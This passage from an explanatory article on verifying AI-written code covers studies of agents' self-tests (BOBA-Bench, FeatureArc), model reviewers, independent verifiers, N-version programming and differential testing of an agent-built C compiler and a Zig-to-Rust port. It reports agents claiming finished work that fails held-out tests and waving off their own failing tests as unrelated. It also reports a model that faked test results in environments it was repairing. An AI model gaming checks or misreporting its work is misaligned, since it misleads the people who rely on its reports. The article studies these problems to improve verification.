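Agents can also weaken a test by using mocks, which replace part of a program and return prepared answers. Mocks are useful when the real part is slow or would charge someone's credit card. But if a test replaces the bill-splitter's rounding routine with a mock and checks only that the splitter called it three times, the test will pass even if the real routine rounds incorrectly. Banik and colleagues cite a developer who complained about test suites that mock the module they are supposed to test.

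The study's data can't show how often tests replace the code they should be testing. Files whose only assertions concerned mocks or saved snapshots of earlier output made up less than 1% of the total, but a test that replaces the code can still compare values, and the study would class it as strong. Finding such tests requires checking which code they run.

### Twenty requests in a row

Developers often ask an agent for the next change before anyone has checked the last one. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) studies the consequences using BOBA-Bench, a benchmark of 280 chains of 20 requests, drawn from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Each request asks for behaviour that the project's developers once added, and their tests of that behaviour serve as held-out tests.

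Ten current models, running in the same simple agent program, attempted every chain eight times. Each request opened a new conversation, in which the agent saw only the new specification and the code left by the previous request. After each request, the researchers ran the held-out tests for that request and for all earlier ones that still applied, but told the agent nothing about the results. They define a silent miss as a request that the agent reports as done even though its work fails those tests.

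The study produced three success rates that are easy to confuse:

| What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|
| A single request succeeds when all the code beneath it has passed its tests | About 95% |
| A request within a chain ends with its own tests passing and no earlier failure left unrepaired | 66% to 84%, depending on the model |
| After the twentieth request, the code passes every held-out test of the chain | 51% on average, from 39% to 67% by model |

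The middle figure counts one mistake many times, because a test that breaks at request 5 and stays broken also counts against requests 6 to 20. Across all ten models, 73% of requests ended with every test passing, 18% had only failures carried over from earlier requests, and 8.6% added a new failure. Even a small rate of new failures adds up over twenty requests, and only 39% of attempts got through a chain without missing a request or breaking a test along the way. In the other attempts that count towards the 51%, the agent had repaired the damage by the end.

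The 95% comes from a different set of requests than the other two figures. The researchers wanted to compare building on an agent's own code with building on the developers' code, after both had passed the tests. They let each agent retry its earlier requests until they passed, and left out those that never did. This excluded at least 40 of the 140 projects for every model, so the remaining requests were probably easier than average. The gap between 95% and 51% therefore doesn't isolate the effect of working unchecked.

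On verified code, success on the next request was at most four percentage points lower when the agent had written the code than when the developers had. Unnoticed mistakes had a larger effect. Three models attempted the same requests both on code containing one of their own unnoticed mistakes and on the developers' correct code, and they failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often on the faulty code. The smallest difference, for Claude Fable 5, could be due to chance.

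The benchmark itself accounts for some of the silent misses. Language models wrote the specifications from the held-out tests, and no human has yet checked whether the two agree. Another model re-ran the doubtful failures and attributed 795 of the 4,787 failed requests, about one in six, to tests that were stricter than the specification or contradicted it. The benchmark also hides the tests for earlier requests, which would normally be in a real project's repository, and this makes broken features harder to notice. In a separate run that left those tests visible, success on the next request rose by four to five points for the two models with usable data.

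### What a green run adds

Agents in BOBA-Bench ran tests before 97% of the 55,487 requests they submitted. Submissions that followed a passing run failed their held-out tests 8.3% of the time. The rate for all submissions was 8.6%, which implies about 9% for those without a passing run, so a passing run barely changed the odds of failure. Of the silent misses, 59% came immediately after a passing run.

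One of these failures involved Cleo, a Python library for building command-line programs. Request 8 was for GPT-5.6 to add markers that a programmer can place above a function, and a single marker was enough to turn the function into a command. Request 9, made in a new conversation, was for several markers to work together on one function. The agent searched the project's history for older behaviour it should preserve. It found that the markers dated only from the latest commit, which was its own work on request 8, and concluded that it could redesign them. It tested the combined form, saw all 41 relevant visible tests pass, and reported the work as complete. The held-out test for request 9 also passed, but two tests from request 8 failed because a single marker no longer created a command.

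Cuadron and Gupta chose this case for its clarity. Request 9 did not mention single markers, so a person might have made the same mistake, but five of the other nine models handled the case correctly on their first attempt. The two failing tests only checked that something was true, so they would probably count as weak under Banik and colleagues' scheme.

The agents in BOBA-Bench seldom wrote lasting tests, since they were instructed not to modify any. In a sample of 600 submissions from an earlier version of the experiment, they had written a test file, temporary or lasting, for 22% of the silent misses and 10% of the successful requests. When an agent's last test run passed and it claimed success but the work failed, half of those runs used the project's existing suite, which could hardly have covered the new behaviour. The 8.3% is therefore weak evidence about test suites that an agent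 writes with care.

*FeatureArc* reports a similar result on larger jobs. Ten agents each built 73 features in two to ten stages, continuing in one session without learning whether earlier stages had passed. The agents' own tests passed at the end of 73.8% of stages, and 52.7% of those stages passed the held-out tests for the new behaviour. The held-out pass rate was 50.4% for all stages and 45.2% for stages that ended with a failing self-test. For Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest agent, it was 68.6% when its own tests passed and 68.1% when a self-test failed.

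These figures imply that about 77% of the stages that met the held-out tests had ended green, compared with about 70% of those that did not. The difference is similarly small when agents are compared on the same stage of the same task, where 52.9% met the held-out tests after ending green and 47.9% did after ending red.

Passing test runs preceded failure far more often in FeatureArc (47%) than in BOBA-Bench (8%), probably because its tasks were bigger. The developers' own version changed 426 lines of source code for a typical FeatureArc stage and 73 for a typical BOBA-Bench request. In both studies, the difficulty of the work was a better guide to the risk of failure than the result of the last test run.

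Earlier mistakes also made green runs less reliable. Of the 713 stages that followed a failure on the held-out tests and still ended green, only 24.5% passed the held-out tests. The agent never noticed the earlier error in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, according to labels that three language models assigned and a researcher spot-checked.

The self-tests' coverage of the specification was a somewhat better sign. When they exercised every acceptance criterion, 54.9% of stages passed the held-out tests, compared with 42.1% when they exercised only some. One of the researchers examined 60 stages where the self-tests covered every criterion and passed but the held-out tests failed. The first expectation that the code violated was stated explicitly in a specification in 34 stages, followed from the specifications in another 12, and followed from the original code in the remaining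 14. The agents could have worked out the right answer in every case, so overly strict held-out tests don't explain these failures.

Agents also tend to dismiss their own failing tests. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing test, the agent said the failure was unrelated to its change or older than it. In only 23 had it run the same test on the starting code, which would have settled the question. Similarly, in at least 43 of 300 sampled silent misses from BOBA-Bench, the agent's last mention of a test reported a failure, and that test later failed in grading.

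Neither study has a comparison group of agents that could not run tests, so these results don't show that agents would do as well without testing. Testing may lead an agent to fix many bugs before it reports that its tests pass, so the bugs that remain are mostly ones its tests can't detect.

### Asking another model to review the work

A second model can review code it did not write by running the program and writing new tests. Cuadron and Gupta had each of their ten models review 2,180 finished implementations. Half were silent misses from the main experiment, and the other half were correct implementations of the same requests by the same agents. The reviewers were not told who had written the code, and each could make up to 60 model calls before accepting it, rejecting it or abstaining.

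The models' verdicts were right 53% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. The four Claude models, the two GLM models and Kimi K3 accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations, while OpenAI's three models rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. The OpenAI models' strictness did not make them better at telling wrong implementations from correct ones. GPT-6 Astra, for example, rejected 58% of the correct implementations and about 59% of the wrong ones.

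Claude Opus 5.5 did best. It accepted about 92% of the correct implementations and 77% of the wrong ones, so in an even mixture an acceptance raises the chance that the code is right from 50% to about 54%. Its rejections are stronger evidence, since it rejected about 23% of the wrong code and 8% of the correct code. In the same mixture, three rejections in four are justified. But most submitted work is correct. If one submission in twelve is wrong, as in the chains, only about one rejection in five would be justified, and an acceptance would add almost no information.

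Writing more tests did not help the reviewers much. They ran their own tests in nearly every review, but those tests failed the wrong implementation and passed the correct one only 2% to 13% of the time. Strict reviewers were also much more lenient with their own work, even when they weren't told it was theirs. Each of OpenAI's models accepted 68% to 82% of its own wrong implementations and 37% to 52% of other models'. This is probably because a model tends to accept the same assumptions in review that it made when writing the code. If so, a model from another company would be a better reviewer, but still a poor one.

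The experiment was a hard test for the reviewers. The agent that wrote each wrong implementation had already accepted it, so the most obvious errors were gone. Some of the code counted as wrong may have been acceptable. If faulty held-out tests account for one silent miss in six, a perfect reviewer would accept about 17% of the implementations counted as wrong, which is still far less than the lenient models accepted. The reviewers had only the request and the code, and a model with access to real user data or a reliable older version of the program might do better.

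### What self-tests are still good for

Tests that record a program's output are useful once someone has confirmed that the output is correct. A test that splitting 101 cents among three people gives 33, 34 and 34, in any order, would catch a later change that turned a correct bill-splitter into F2. But if such tests are added before anyone has checked the output, any bugs in it become expected results, and fixing them will make the tests fail.

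An agent's own tests also show how it understood the task, often more plainly than its code does. A reviewer can easily miss the problem in a line of code that rounds each share separately, but anyone who reads a test that expects 100 cents to be split into 33, 33 and 33 can notice that a cent is missing. This works only if the test states its expected answers as plain values. If it computes them with the splitting function or a copy of its formula, the reader doesn't see the numbers.

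A failing self-test deserves more attention than the agents in these studies gave it. If an agent reports that a failure is older than its change, it should include the result of the same test on the code it started from. If the test passed there, the change probably caused the failure, although a test whose results vary between runs can mislead. If the test failed there too, the change did not introduce the failure, but it may still matter, because in a series of unchecked requests the starting code is often the agent's own earlier work.

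## Choosing where the expected answers come from

An agent bases its tests and code on the same reading of the task, so catching a misreading requires expected answers from another source. Before anyone writes a test, the person who commissioned the software, or someone acting for them, splits the requirement into claims that a single result could refute, lists what the specification leaves open, and chooses a source for each claim's expected answer.

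### Claims that a result could refute

"The program splits bills fairly" is too vague to test, because people could argue about almost any result. The bill-splitter's specification contains three sharper claims:

| Claim | A result that refutes it |
|---|---|
| Every share is a whole number of cents | 33⅓ cents each when three people split 100 |
| The shares add up to the total | 33, 33 and 33 for 100 cents |
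| No share is more than one cent from its exact proportion | 33, 33 and 35 for 101 cents split equally |

The specification also leaves open who gets the extra cent, whether a total can be negative (as in a refund), and whether the same bill must always be split the same way. If every weight is zero, the exact proportion is undefined, because computing it means dividing by zero.

A person with weight zero raises a different problem. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla share a 100-cent bill equally, and Dan, who ate nothing, is last on the list with weight zero. F2 gives the leftover cent to the last person, so the shares are 33, 33, 33 and 1. They add up to 100, and Dan's share is one cent from his exact proportion of zero. All three claims hold, yet most people would say Dan should pay nothing.

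Only the person who asked for the program can settle this. They might want to list the restaurant with weight zero so that it absorbs an odd cent. If they answer that Dan pays nothing, it is enough to change "no more than one cent" in the third claim to "less than one cent". Dan's share must then be 0, and two people with equal weights must split 100 cents as 50 and 50, not 49 and 51. Every bill with at least one positive weight can still be split, because rounding the shares down never leaves more spare cents than there are people whose exact share includes a fraction of a cent.

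They can also leave a point open on purpose, such as who gets the extra cent.

Sion and April propose recording these decisions in a Verification Contract, which a person approves before any code exists. For each requirement, the contract lists claims that a test could refute, the evidence each claim needs, and any open questions. In their example, the requirement is that users can read only the documents they own. It becomes four claims:

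- Nobody gets a document without logging in.
- No request by one user returns another user's document, whether through a direct link, a list, a search, a later page of results or an export.
- The service rejects an expired login token.
- A deleted document never comes back.

The open question is whether an administrator may read everything.

Because the contract is written before the code, the builder can't adjust the contract's claims to suit what it built. The contract's length also depends on the number of requirements and risks rather than the amount of code, which determines the length of a code review. Sion and April's experiment didn't test these arguments, because its verifiers worked directly from the specification and nobody wrote a contract.

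### Sources of expected answers

Two tests can look the same but deserve different amounts of trust. If a test expects the first person to get the spare cent, that expectation may come from the specification, or only from what the model that wrote the test usually produces. Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies of test oracles that language models had written or acted as, and sorted them by what could be cited to defend a verdict. The table is based on their categories, but its cost entries are rough judgements because the review did not measure cost.

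| Source | Cost | Reach | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Low if one exists, though someone has to turn it into tests | Everything the text settles | Misreading the text, or filling a gap with a guess |
| Domain expert | High for each answer | Any case, including those the specification leaves open | Slips in long calculations; too few cases |
| Existing implementation | Low for each answer, but few projects have one | Any input that both programs accept | A bug that both programs share |
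| General rule | Some thought at first, then almost nothing | Any input, but only one aspect of the output | Wrong outputs that also obey the rule |
| Recorded behaviour of the current code | Almost nothing | Later changes to that behaviour | Existing bugs that become expected answers |
| A model's own knowledge | Low | Almost anything | A plausible invention that nobody can trace |

Mughal and Bilal would call a general rule such as "the shares add up to the total" a form of oracle rather than a source, because its authority still comes from the specification. They also count crashes and malformed output as a source. Checking for these takes no extra work and is possible for any program, but it misses the bug in F1, which loses a cent without crashing.

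The order of the table is not a ranking. Mughal and Bilal order sources by how well one can defend their verdicts. They base this order on a conceptual argument rather than measured error rates, and they note that a faulty specification can be a worse guide than a well-tested program. Their practical advice depends on what a project already has. Documentation, if available, is the best-supported source, and a trusted second implementation allows direct comparison. Visual interfaces seldom have a precise specification, so researchers mostly rely on a model's judgement, and Mughal and Bilal advise adding human review or another independent check.

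In the studies reviewed, the specification was the main source of expected answers in 35 cases. Existing code or tests and a model's own knowledge were the main source in 17 cases each. A reader who knows only that an AI judge checked a result therefore has little basis for deciding how far to trust it, because the judge may have worked from a specification, a person's criteria or memory.

A model can derive the wrong answers even from a written requirement. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (Ma and Eisty, 2026) tested five models on ten real bugs from a Java library. The models wrote oracles from plain-language descriptions of the correct behaviour, without seeing the code. Measured against the researchers' handwritten oracle, their average accuracy ranged from 66% for Mistral-7B to 89% for DeepSeek-V3. The handwritten oracle was also imperfect, agreeing with the library's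 actual code only about 96% of the time. All five models got a calendar lookup right but had trouble with a rule that chose a number type by counting digits. The study is small and the models are old.

Four of the five models agreed more closely with the requirement than with the code, as one would hope from oracles derived without the code, but the differences were only two to three percentage points.

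For the bill-splitter, the three claims come from the specification, and a program can check them on any bill without knowing the correct split. The answer about Dan comes from the person who asked for the bill-splitter. Someone should also work out a few awkward bills by hand, because the checking program can contain mistakes too.

### Four kinds of independence

Often the practical way to derive expected answers is to give the specification to a second agent. The builder is the agent that writes the code, and the verifier is the agent or person that derives the checks. Sion and April describe how the builder and verifier can be separate, adapting independent verification from IEEE 1012, a standard for critical software.

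Independence of context means the verifier doesn't see the builder's conversation, code, tests or explanations. A verifier that reads F1 along with a comment saying "round each share to the nearest cent" may accept that interpretation and write tests to match. Starting a new conversation with only the specification and the function names avoids this and takes little extra work.

Independence of model means using a different model, preferably from another company, because two copies of one model have the same training and may make the same mistake even in separate conversations. The review experiment by Cuadron and Gupta supports this concern. OpenAI's three models and three others accepted wrong code more often when they had written it themselves. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own wrong implementations and 75% of those by other models, and Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 showed smaller differences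 in the same direction. The other four reviewers showed no clear preference.

Independence of management means that the builder's process can't start, configure or stop the verifier. While preparing BOBA-Bench, Cuadron and Gupta had GPT-5.6 repair software environments, and accepted a repair if the projects' tests then gave the expected results. But those tests ran inside the environment that the model was editing, so the check wasn't independent of the model. An audit found environments that faked the results, for example by changing a pass to a failure where the check expected a failure. They discarded 32 environments and moved the check to a separate container.

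Independence of incentive means the verifier gains nothing when the builder succeeds. A verifier rewarded for getting a change released has the same reason as the builder to overlook a problem. Sion and April also forbid the verifier from repairing the code, because it would then be judging its own work.

None of this protects against a mistake in the specification, because both sides read the same text. Sion and April's experiment tested only independence of context and of model, so they support the other two kinds only with argument and experience with critical software.

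### Separate authors can make the same mistakes

In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers developed N-version programming on the assumption that people who work separately will make different mistakes. Several teams write the same program, and a vote among the programs decides each output. Some supporters argued that the method also reduced the work of testing, because an answer could be counted as correct whenever two programs agreed.

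*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right on more than 99% of the tests.

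However, two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced about 126 such tests. Shared failures were therefore about ten times as common as expected, far beyond what chance could explain (z = 100.51). On two tests, eight programs failed together.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and every shared fault that the researchers had examined affected programs from both universities. In one case, the programs had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry and computer arithmetic, not the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. They warned that their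 result came from one small program and did not show that N-version programming never works.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They combined 23 models and five agent programs with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the initial 200 tests. On the million further tests, two or more failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Using another agent program or another language often made no difference. There were 158 pairs in which two different agent programs had each written faulty code, and in 87 of them both pieces of code failed on exactly the same inputs.

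Most of the faults were in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, as the specification required. Many agents calculated the circle through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. A smaller group of failures came from an ambiguity in the specification's rule for comparing angles.

Comparing separate versions was still useful. The average number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for majority votes among three programs. Most of the gain came from outvoting the worst program, which had failed 10,469 times. Some groups of three still failed on 419 tests because at least two members had the same fault.

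Agreement between two separately derived answers is evidence that they are correct, but much weaker evidence than multiplying their error rates would suggest. It is probably weakest where the problem is hardest. There, a different kind of source, such as an example worked out on paper, may add more than another answer derived from the same specification.

### A verifier that reads the specification first

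Sion and April measured how much an independent verifier adds to the builder's own tests. They used three services, each with ten requirements, a reference implementation and a set of seeded faults (46 across the three services). Each fault was a small edit to the reference implementation that passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones. The researchers wrote the service for documents and payments themselves. Mistral Medium 3.5 wrote the one for booking rooms, and Qwen 3.7-Plus wrote the one for lending equipment.

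In each of five runs per service, Claude Sonnet 5.5 built the program and wrote its own tests. A verifier then wrote more tests in a new conversation. In the full procedure, the verifier first wrote tests from the specification alone. It could not change these tests after reading the program, but it could add more. It was also given copies of the program with small changes that its tests had failed to detect. For comparison, some verifiers worked only from the specification, others had the code from the start, and GPT-5.5 repeated the full procedure.

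| Author of the tests | What it could see | Seeded faults detected | Tests that were false oracles |
|---|---|---|---|
| The builder | Specification, visible tests and its own code | 85.1% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, new conversation | Specification only | 90.6% | 1.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, new conversation | Specification and code | 93.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, new conversation | Specification, then code | 95.4% | 0.7% |
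| GPT-5.5 | Specification, then code | 85.1% | 2.3% |

On average, the builder's tests missed about seven of the 46 faults, while tests from the verifier that followed the full procedure missed about two. The verifier did better on 11 faults, worse on one and the same on the other 34 (p = 0.006 after correction for two comparisons). Both found the same 14 of 15 faults in the equipment service in every run, so the verifier's advantage came entirely from two other services. A bug in the test runner made the verifiers' results look slightly worse than they were, but rescoring did not change the conclusions.

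All the builder's programs were correct, so there was no gap between visible and held-out test results, and the study can't measure how often a verifier catches a builder's real mistakes. In a pilot on 20 small programming tasks, the builder failed only one, where the hidden test required behaviour that the specification left open.

Correct code also makes it hard to judge the value of reading the specification first. The verifier that saw the code from the start detected slightly more faults than the one that never saw it (93.7% against 90.6%), but it couldn't have learned wrong answers from correct code, the way verifiers sometimes did from faulty code in the experiment by Charoosaei and colleagues.

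Working from the specification helped more clearly with finding its gaps. Verifiers that began without the code raised at least one open question in 91.1% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left five points open in the document service, including whether it should ignore case in letters outside basic English. The Claude verifier that saw only the specification raised this question in four of five runs, and the one that followed the full procedure raised it in three. The builder, GPT-5.5 and the verifier that had the code from the start never raised it. No verifier asked whether an administrator may read every document, so a person still has to look for missing questions.

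GPT-5.5 did worse than the Claude verifier on 13 faults and better on none, but this is only weak evidence that a model from another company adds nothing. The comparison covers one pair of models, and Sion and April point out that it can't separate the effect of using another company's model from the effect of using a less capable one. GPT-5.5 also used about half as many tokens (70,000 per run against 126,000), so it may have done less work. Most importantly, a different model should help most when the builder has misread the specification, and the builder never did so in this study.

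Knight and Leveson's result is consistent with either outcome. It shows that different programmers share more mistakes than one would hope, but it does not show that they share all of them. In the repeat by Ron and colleagues, only one of four coding agents produced faulty programs, and the programs written with OpenAI's Codex had no failures. Comparing a faulty program with one of the Codex programs would have exposed the fault. It therefore makes sense to start with a new conversation, which is easy and has some evidence behind it, and to add another company's model where an error would be serious.

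### How a few wrong tests reject many correct programs

In Sion and April's study, between 0.7% and 2.3% of the verifiers' tests were false oracles. Cuadron and Gupta's results look far worse. They had four models write test suites from the specification alone, eight suites for one request in each project. The developers' correct code passed only 30% to 56% of these suites.

| Model that wrote the suites | Suites that passed the correct human code | Suites that failed wrong implementations | Projects behind the last figure |
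|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 56% | 13% | 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 42% | 84% | 20 |
| Kimi K3 | 36% | 69% | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 | 30% | 51% | 10 |

The results differ partly because the studies count different things. Sion and April's percentage is per test, while Cuadron and Gupta's is per suite, and a suite passes correct code only if every test in it does. If 1% of tests are wrong and the errors are independent, a suite of 40 tests has no wrong test 67% of the time (0.99^40), and a suite of 100 only 37% of the time. On the same assumption, error rates of 1.4% to 3% per test would produce Cuadron and Gupta's 30% to 56% for suites of 40 tests. Real errors are not independent, since one misreading can spoil several tests, so more suites have no wrong test than this calculation predicts for the same error rate.

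Sion and April also counted results by suite, treating each set of tests as a release gate that blocks a program if any test fails. With the test runner's fault corrected, the tests written from the specification alone blocked a correct program in 6 of 15 runs, and those from the full procedure blocked one in 8. So 60% and 47% of correct programs got through, close to the range in BOBA-Bench. GPT-5.5's tests blocked no correct programs, although they had the highest error rate. This is possible because the researchers measured the error rate on the reference implementation but applied the gate to the builder's final program.

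The tasks also differ. Sion and April's services were standalone and had unusually precise specifications. BOBA-Bench asks for changes to real projects, where the developers' code reflects many decisions that a specification may not mention. That code will fail a test that assumes a different but reasonable decision. Another 11% to 24% of the suites in BOBA-Bench could not run, which may account for some of the failures.

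The test suites written by Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 rejected the developers' correct code more often than they rejected wrong implementations. The comparison is rough because the two rates come from different sets of projects, and the rates for wrong code come from very few projects. Each model was testing wrong code that it had written in another attempt. If it misread the specification the same way both times, its tests would accept its own mistake and reject the developers' correct code.

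Mughal and Bilal's literature review found 38 studies that reported oracles that were too weak and only 11 that reported oracles that were too strict. They caution that a problem may be more or less common than the number of reports implies, and results from BOBA-Bench suggest that overly strict oracles deserve more attention.

A failure in such a suite is therefore a reason to examine the failing test before changing the code. Whoever writes a test should record the claim it checks and the source of that claim. Most of the false oracles in Sion and April's study required behaviour that the specification left open, such as accepting passwords made of characters that the computer can't encode. If nobody can point to a sentence or a decision that supports the expected answer, the person who asked for the software should decide what the answer is, and the test should not block a release until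 they do.

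## Comparing the code with a reference implementation

Sometimes a program that does the job already exists, as when an agent is replacing an old billing system or translating a library into another language. That program can serve as a reference implementation, which supplies an expected answer for any input it accepts. Differential testing means running the reference and the new code on the same inputs and investigating every disagreement.

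### From thousands of bills to one disagreement

Suppose the new bill-splitter will replace one that a company has used for years. The old program is a suitable reference if the company wants to keep the same behaviour. If there is no old program, someone can write a simple program to use as the reference, even if it is slow.

A generator then produces thousands of bills. Random numbers alone seldom produce the awkward ones. If totals range up to a million cents, for instance, hardly any bill will have fewer cents than people. The generator should therefore deliberately produce tiny totals, long lists and zero weights, along with bills that both programs should reject.

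Before comparing the answers, the tester has to remove differences that the specification permits. If the old program gives a spare cent to the first person and the new one gives it to the last, they will disagree on many bills although both are right. Sorting each list of shares before the comparison would hide this difference, but it would also let through a program that returns 60 and 30 instead of 30 and 60. Sorting only among people with equal weights would catch that fault but would still leave some permitted differences. For 100 cents with weights 1 and 2, one program may return 33 and 67 and the other 34 and 66, and the specification allows both. The simplest solution is to add the old program's rule for the spare cent to the specification, so that it no longer permits any differences.

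The comparison should cover errors as well as answers. If every weight is zero, both programs should report an error instead of splitting the bill. Their error messages can differ, but if one program reports an error and the other returns shares, somebody has to find out why. The same applies if only one of them crashes or never finishes.

A disagreement on a long bill is hard to understand, so the next step is to shrink the bill. A reducer removes people and lowers the numbers, keeping each change only if the programs still disagree. For F2, which gives the whole remainder to the last person, the reducer can shrink a bill of 1,234,567 cents split among forty people to one of 2 cents split among three people with equal weights. F2 returns 0, 0 and 2, which clearly charges the last person too much.

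Finally, someone checks the shrunken case against the specification to decide which program is wrong. If the specification doesn't settle the question, the person who asked for the software has to decide. If a third program agrees with one of the two, that only suggests which is right, because separate authors often make the same mistake.

### Testing compilers against each other

William McKeeman named differential testing in a 1998 paper. Compilers suit the method because several exist for C, and a generator can write as many C programs as a tester wants. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes three years of work with Csmith, a generator of random C programs, during which the team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently translated others incorrectly.

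Csmith generates programs without their expected output, so testers compile each program with two compilers, run both executables and compare the output. They can also compare two modes of one compiler, such as compiling with and without optimisation, but a bug in a part that both modes use will affect both outputs.

### GCC as a check on Claude's C Compiler

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic describes using a reference on a much larger project. Sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler from scratch in two weeks for almost $20,000. Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and other feedback the agents received, because an agent with a faulty check would solve the wrong problem.

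At first, the agents worked on compiler test suites, which contain hundreds of separate programs, so each agent could choose a different failing test. Dividing the work this way stopped working when they began to compile the Linux kernel, which is in effect one enormous test. All sixteen agents ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's changes.

Carlini solved the problem by using GCC, the established compiler. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault was not in the files Claude's compiler had translated. If it failed, the agents could recompile some of those files with GCC and try again until they had narrowed down the faulty ones. Each agent could now search a different set of files. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding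 those pairs took a further round of systematic elimination.

This method requires a way to tell whether the whole kernel works, but not an expected output for each file. It also requires parts built by the new program to fit together with parts built by the reference, as compiled C files do but most software does not.

The finished compiler could build a bootable Linux for three types of processor, as well as large programs such as the PostgreSQL database. It passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including GCC's "torture" suite of difficult programs.

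### Programs that should not compile

Zhao and colleagues later ran Claude's C Compiler on their own C compiler task. They give its size as 186,000 lines and mention continuous human supervision, while Carlini gives 100,000 lines and says the agents worked without active human intervention. The sizes may differ because Carlini planned to let the agents continue after his post. His account of the supervision is first-hand.

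The compiler passed 97.8% of the 46 visible tests and 83.3% of the 299 held-out ones. It handled valid programs well, including more than 97% of those that combined several features. Nearly all its failures were on the 61 tests with invalid programs. It accepted programs that GCC rejects, including one that passed three values to a function with two parameters, one that declared the same variable twice, and one that used "break", the command for leaving a loop, outside a loop.

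The compiler passed 83.3% of the 299 tests, which leaves only about 50 failures. At least 11 of the 61 tests therefore passed, so the compiler must have rejected some invalid programs. But the torture suite, which the agents had relied on, checks only that valid programs give correct results, so a compiler can pass all of it without detecting any errors in the code it receives.

GCC was available throughout the project and could have exposed the gap. A tester can take a valid program, add an argument to a function call or repeat a declaration, and compile the result with both compilers. GCC's response shows whether the edit made the program invalid. The Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) also points to a free collection of ready-made tests for the 80 clauses in the C standard that set out constraints of this kind.

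The same applies to simpler programs. If every generated bill has a positive total and at least one positive weight, the comparison doesn't test how the program handles an empty list of people or a negative total. Valid inputs are still necessary, because a program that rejects everything would handle all the invalid ones correctly.

### Random programs find eleven bugs

Claude's compiler also made mistakes on valid programs. A report on GitHub listed 14 errors on 101 programs from Csmith and five on 101 programs from YARPGen, a similar generator that can compute its programs' expected output. Regehr (2026), whose research group developed both tools, decided to investigate how serious the problems were.

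He ran YARPGen against the compiler in a loop. Whenever the compiler translated a program incorrectly, he used a reducer to shrink the program to a few lines. He then gave the result to OpenAI's Codex and asked it to fix the bug and add a test. Codex had GCC and another established compiler, LLVM, for comparison. Most of the bugs involved confusion between signed and unsigned numbers or between numbers of different sizes. For example, one shrunken program did little more than divide 3,357,492,005 by 3 and print the answer. The first number is too big for a signed 32-bit integer.

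After 11 fixes, about 200,000 new YARPGen programs produced no errors overnight, and neither did about 200,000 from Csmith. If 200,000 random tests all pass, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1.5 in 100,000. The compiler could evidently handle programs other than its original tests, although Regehr had thought it entirely possible that it was too specialised to do so.

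That confidence applies only to the kind of program the generators produce. Regehr expects more bugs in parts of C that the generators don't cover, and none of the 11 fixes involved rejecting invalid programs. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) report that after Csmith had apparently run out of bugs to find in GCC and LLVM, other techniques found many more. Generators have biases, so one that finds nothing new may never reach the faulty parts of a compiler.

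In *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles* (2026), Regehr argues that the compiler would not have had these bugs if its agents had used the two generators from the start. He counts 34 bugs there but doesn't explain why this differs from the 11 fixes. His argument is plausible, since Codex fixed the bugs with only small examples as guidance. But a generator of valid programs would not have helped with invalid programs.

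### Half a million lines from Zig to Rust

A port, a translation of a program into another language, is the most natural case for differential testing because the old program can serve as the reference. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the port of Bun, a widely used program that runs JavaScript and TypeScript code outside the browser. Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and memory-management mistakes had caused many crashes and leaks. In 11 days, up to 64 Claude agents at a time rewrote it in Rust, which prevents many of those mistakes. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so his post is a company's account of its own product.

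Sumner mainly checked the port with Bun's existing test suite, which it had to pass in full on six platforms before he merged it. On Debian Linux, the suite contained 60,624 tests with nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests, and that he confirmed they were really running. Other agents also reviewed the changes for mistakes. Sumner did not compare the outputs of the old and new versions on generated inputs.

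Bun's test suite was written in TypeScript, which Bun runs, so it worked unchanged on the new version. Many projects have tests in the language they are leaving, and translating those tests can weaken them. Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, had three current agents translate the C++ tests of 50 projects into Rust, then planted small bugs in the code. On average, the original tests detected 56% of the bugs in the C++ programs, and the translated tests detected 49% to 51% of those in the Rust versions. In 55% of the projects, the translated tests did worse than the originals. A port is safer if its tests run the program from outside, through its commands or files, because those tests don't need translating.

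By July 2026, the Bun team knew of 19 faults that the port had introduced, and had fixed them all. Sumner explains four, most of them in lines that look almost the same in both languages but behave differently:

| What changed | Zig version | Rust version | Input that reveals the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| An update placed inside a debugging check | Ran in every build | Disappeared from release builds | Editing certain React pages while a release build is running |
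| UTF-16 text with an odd number of bytes | Ignored the last byte | Crashed | A file with one byte too many |
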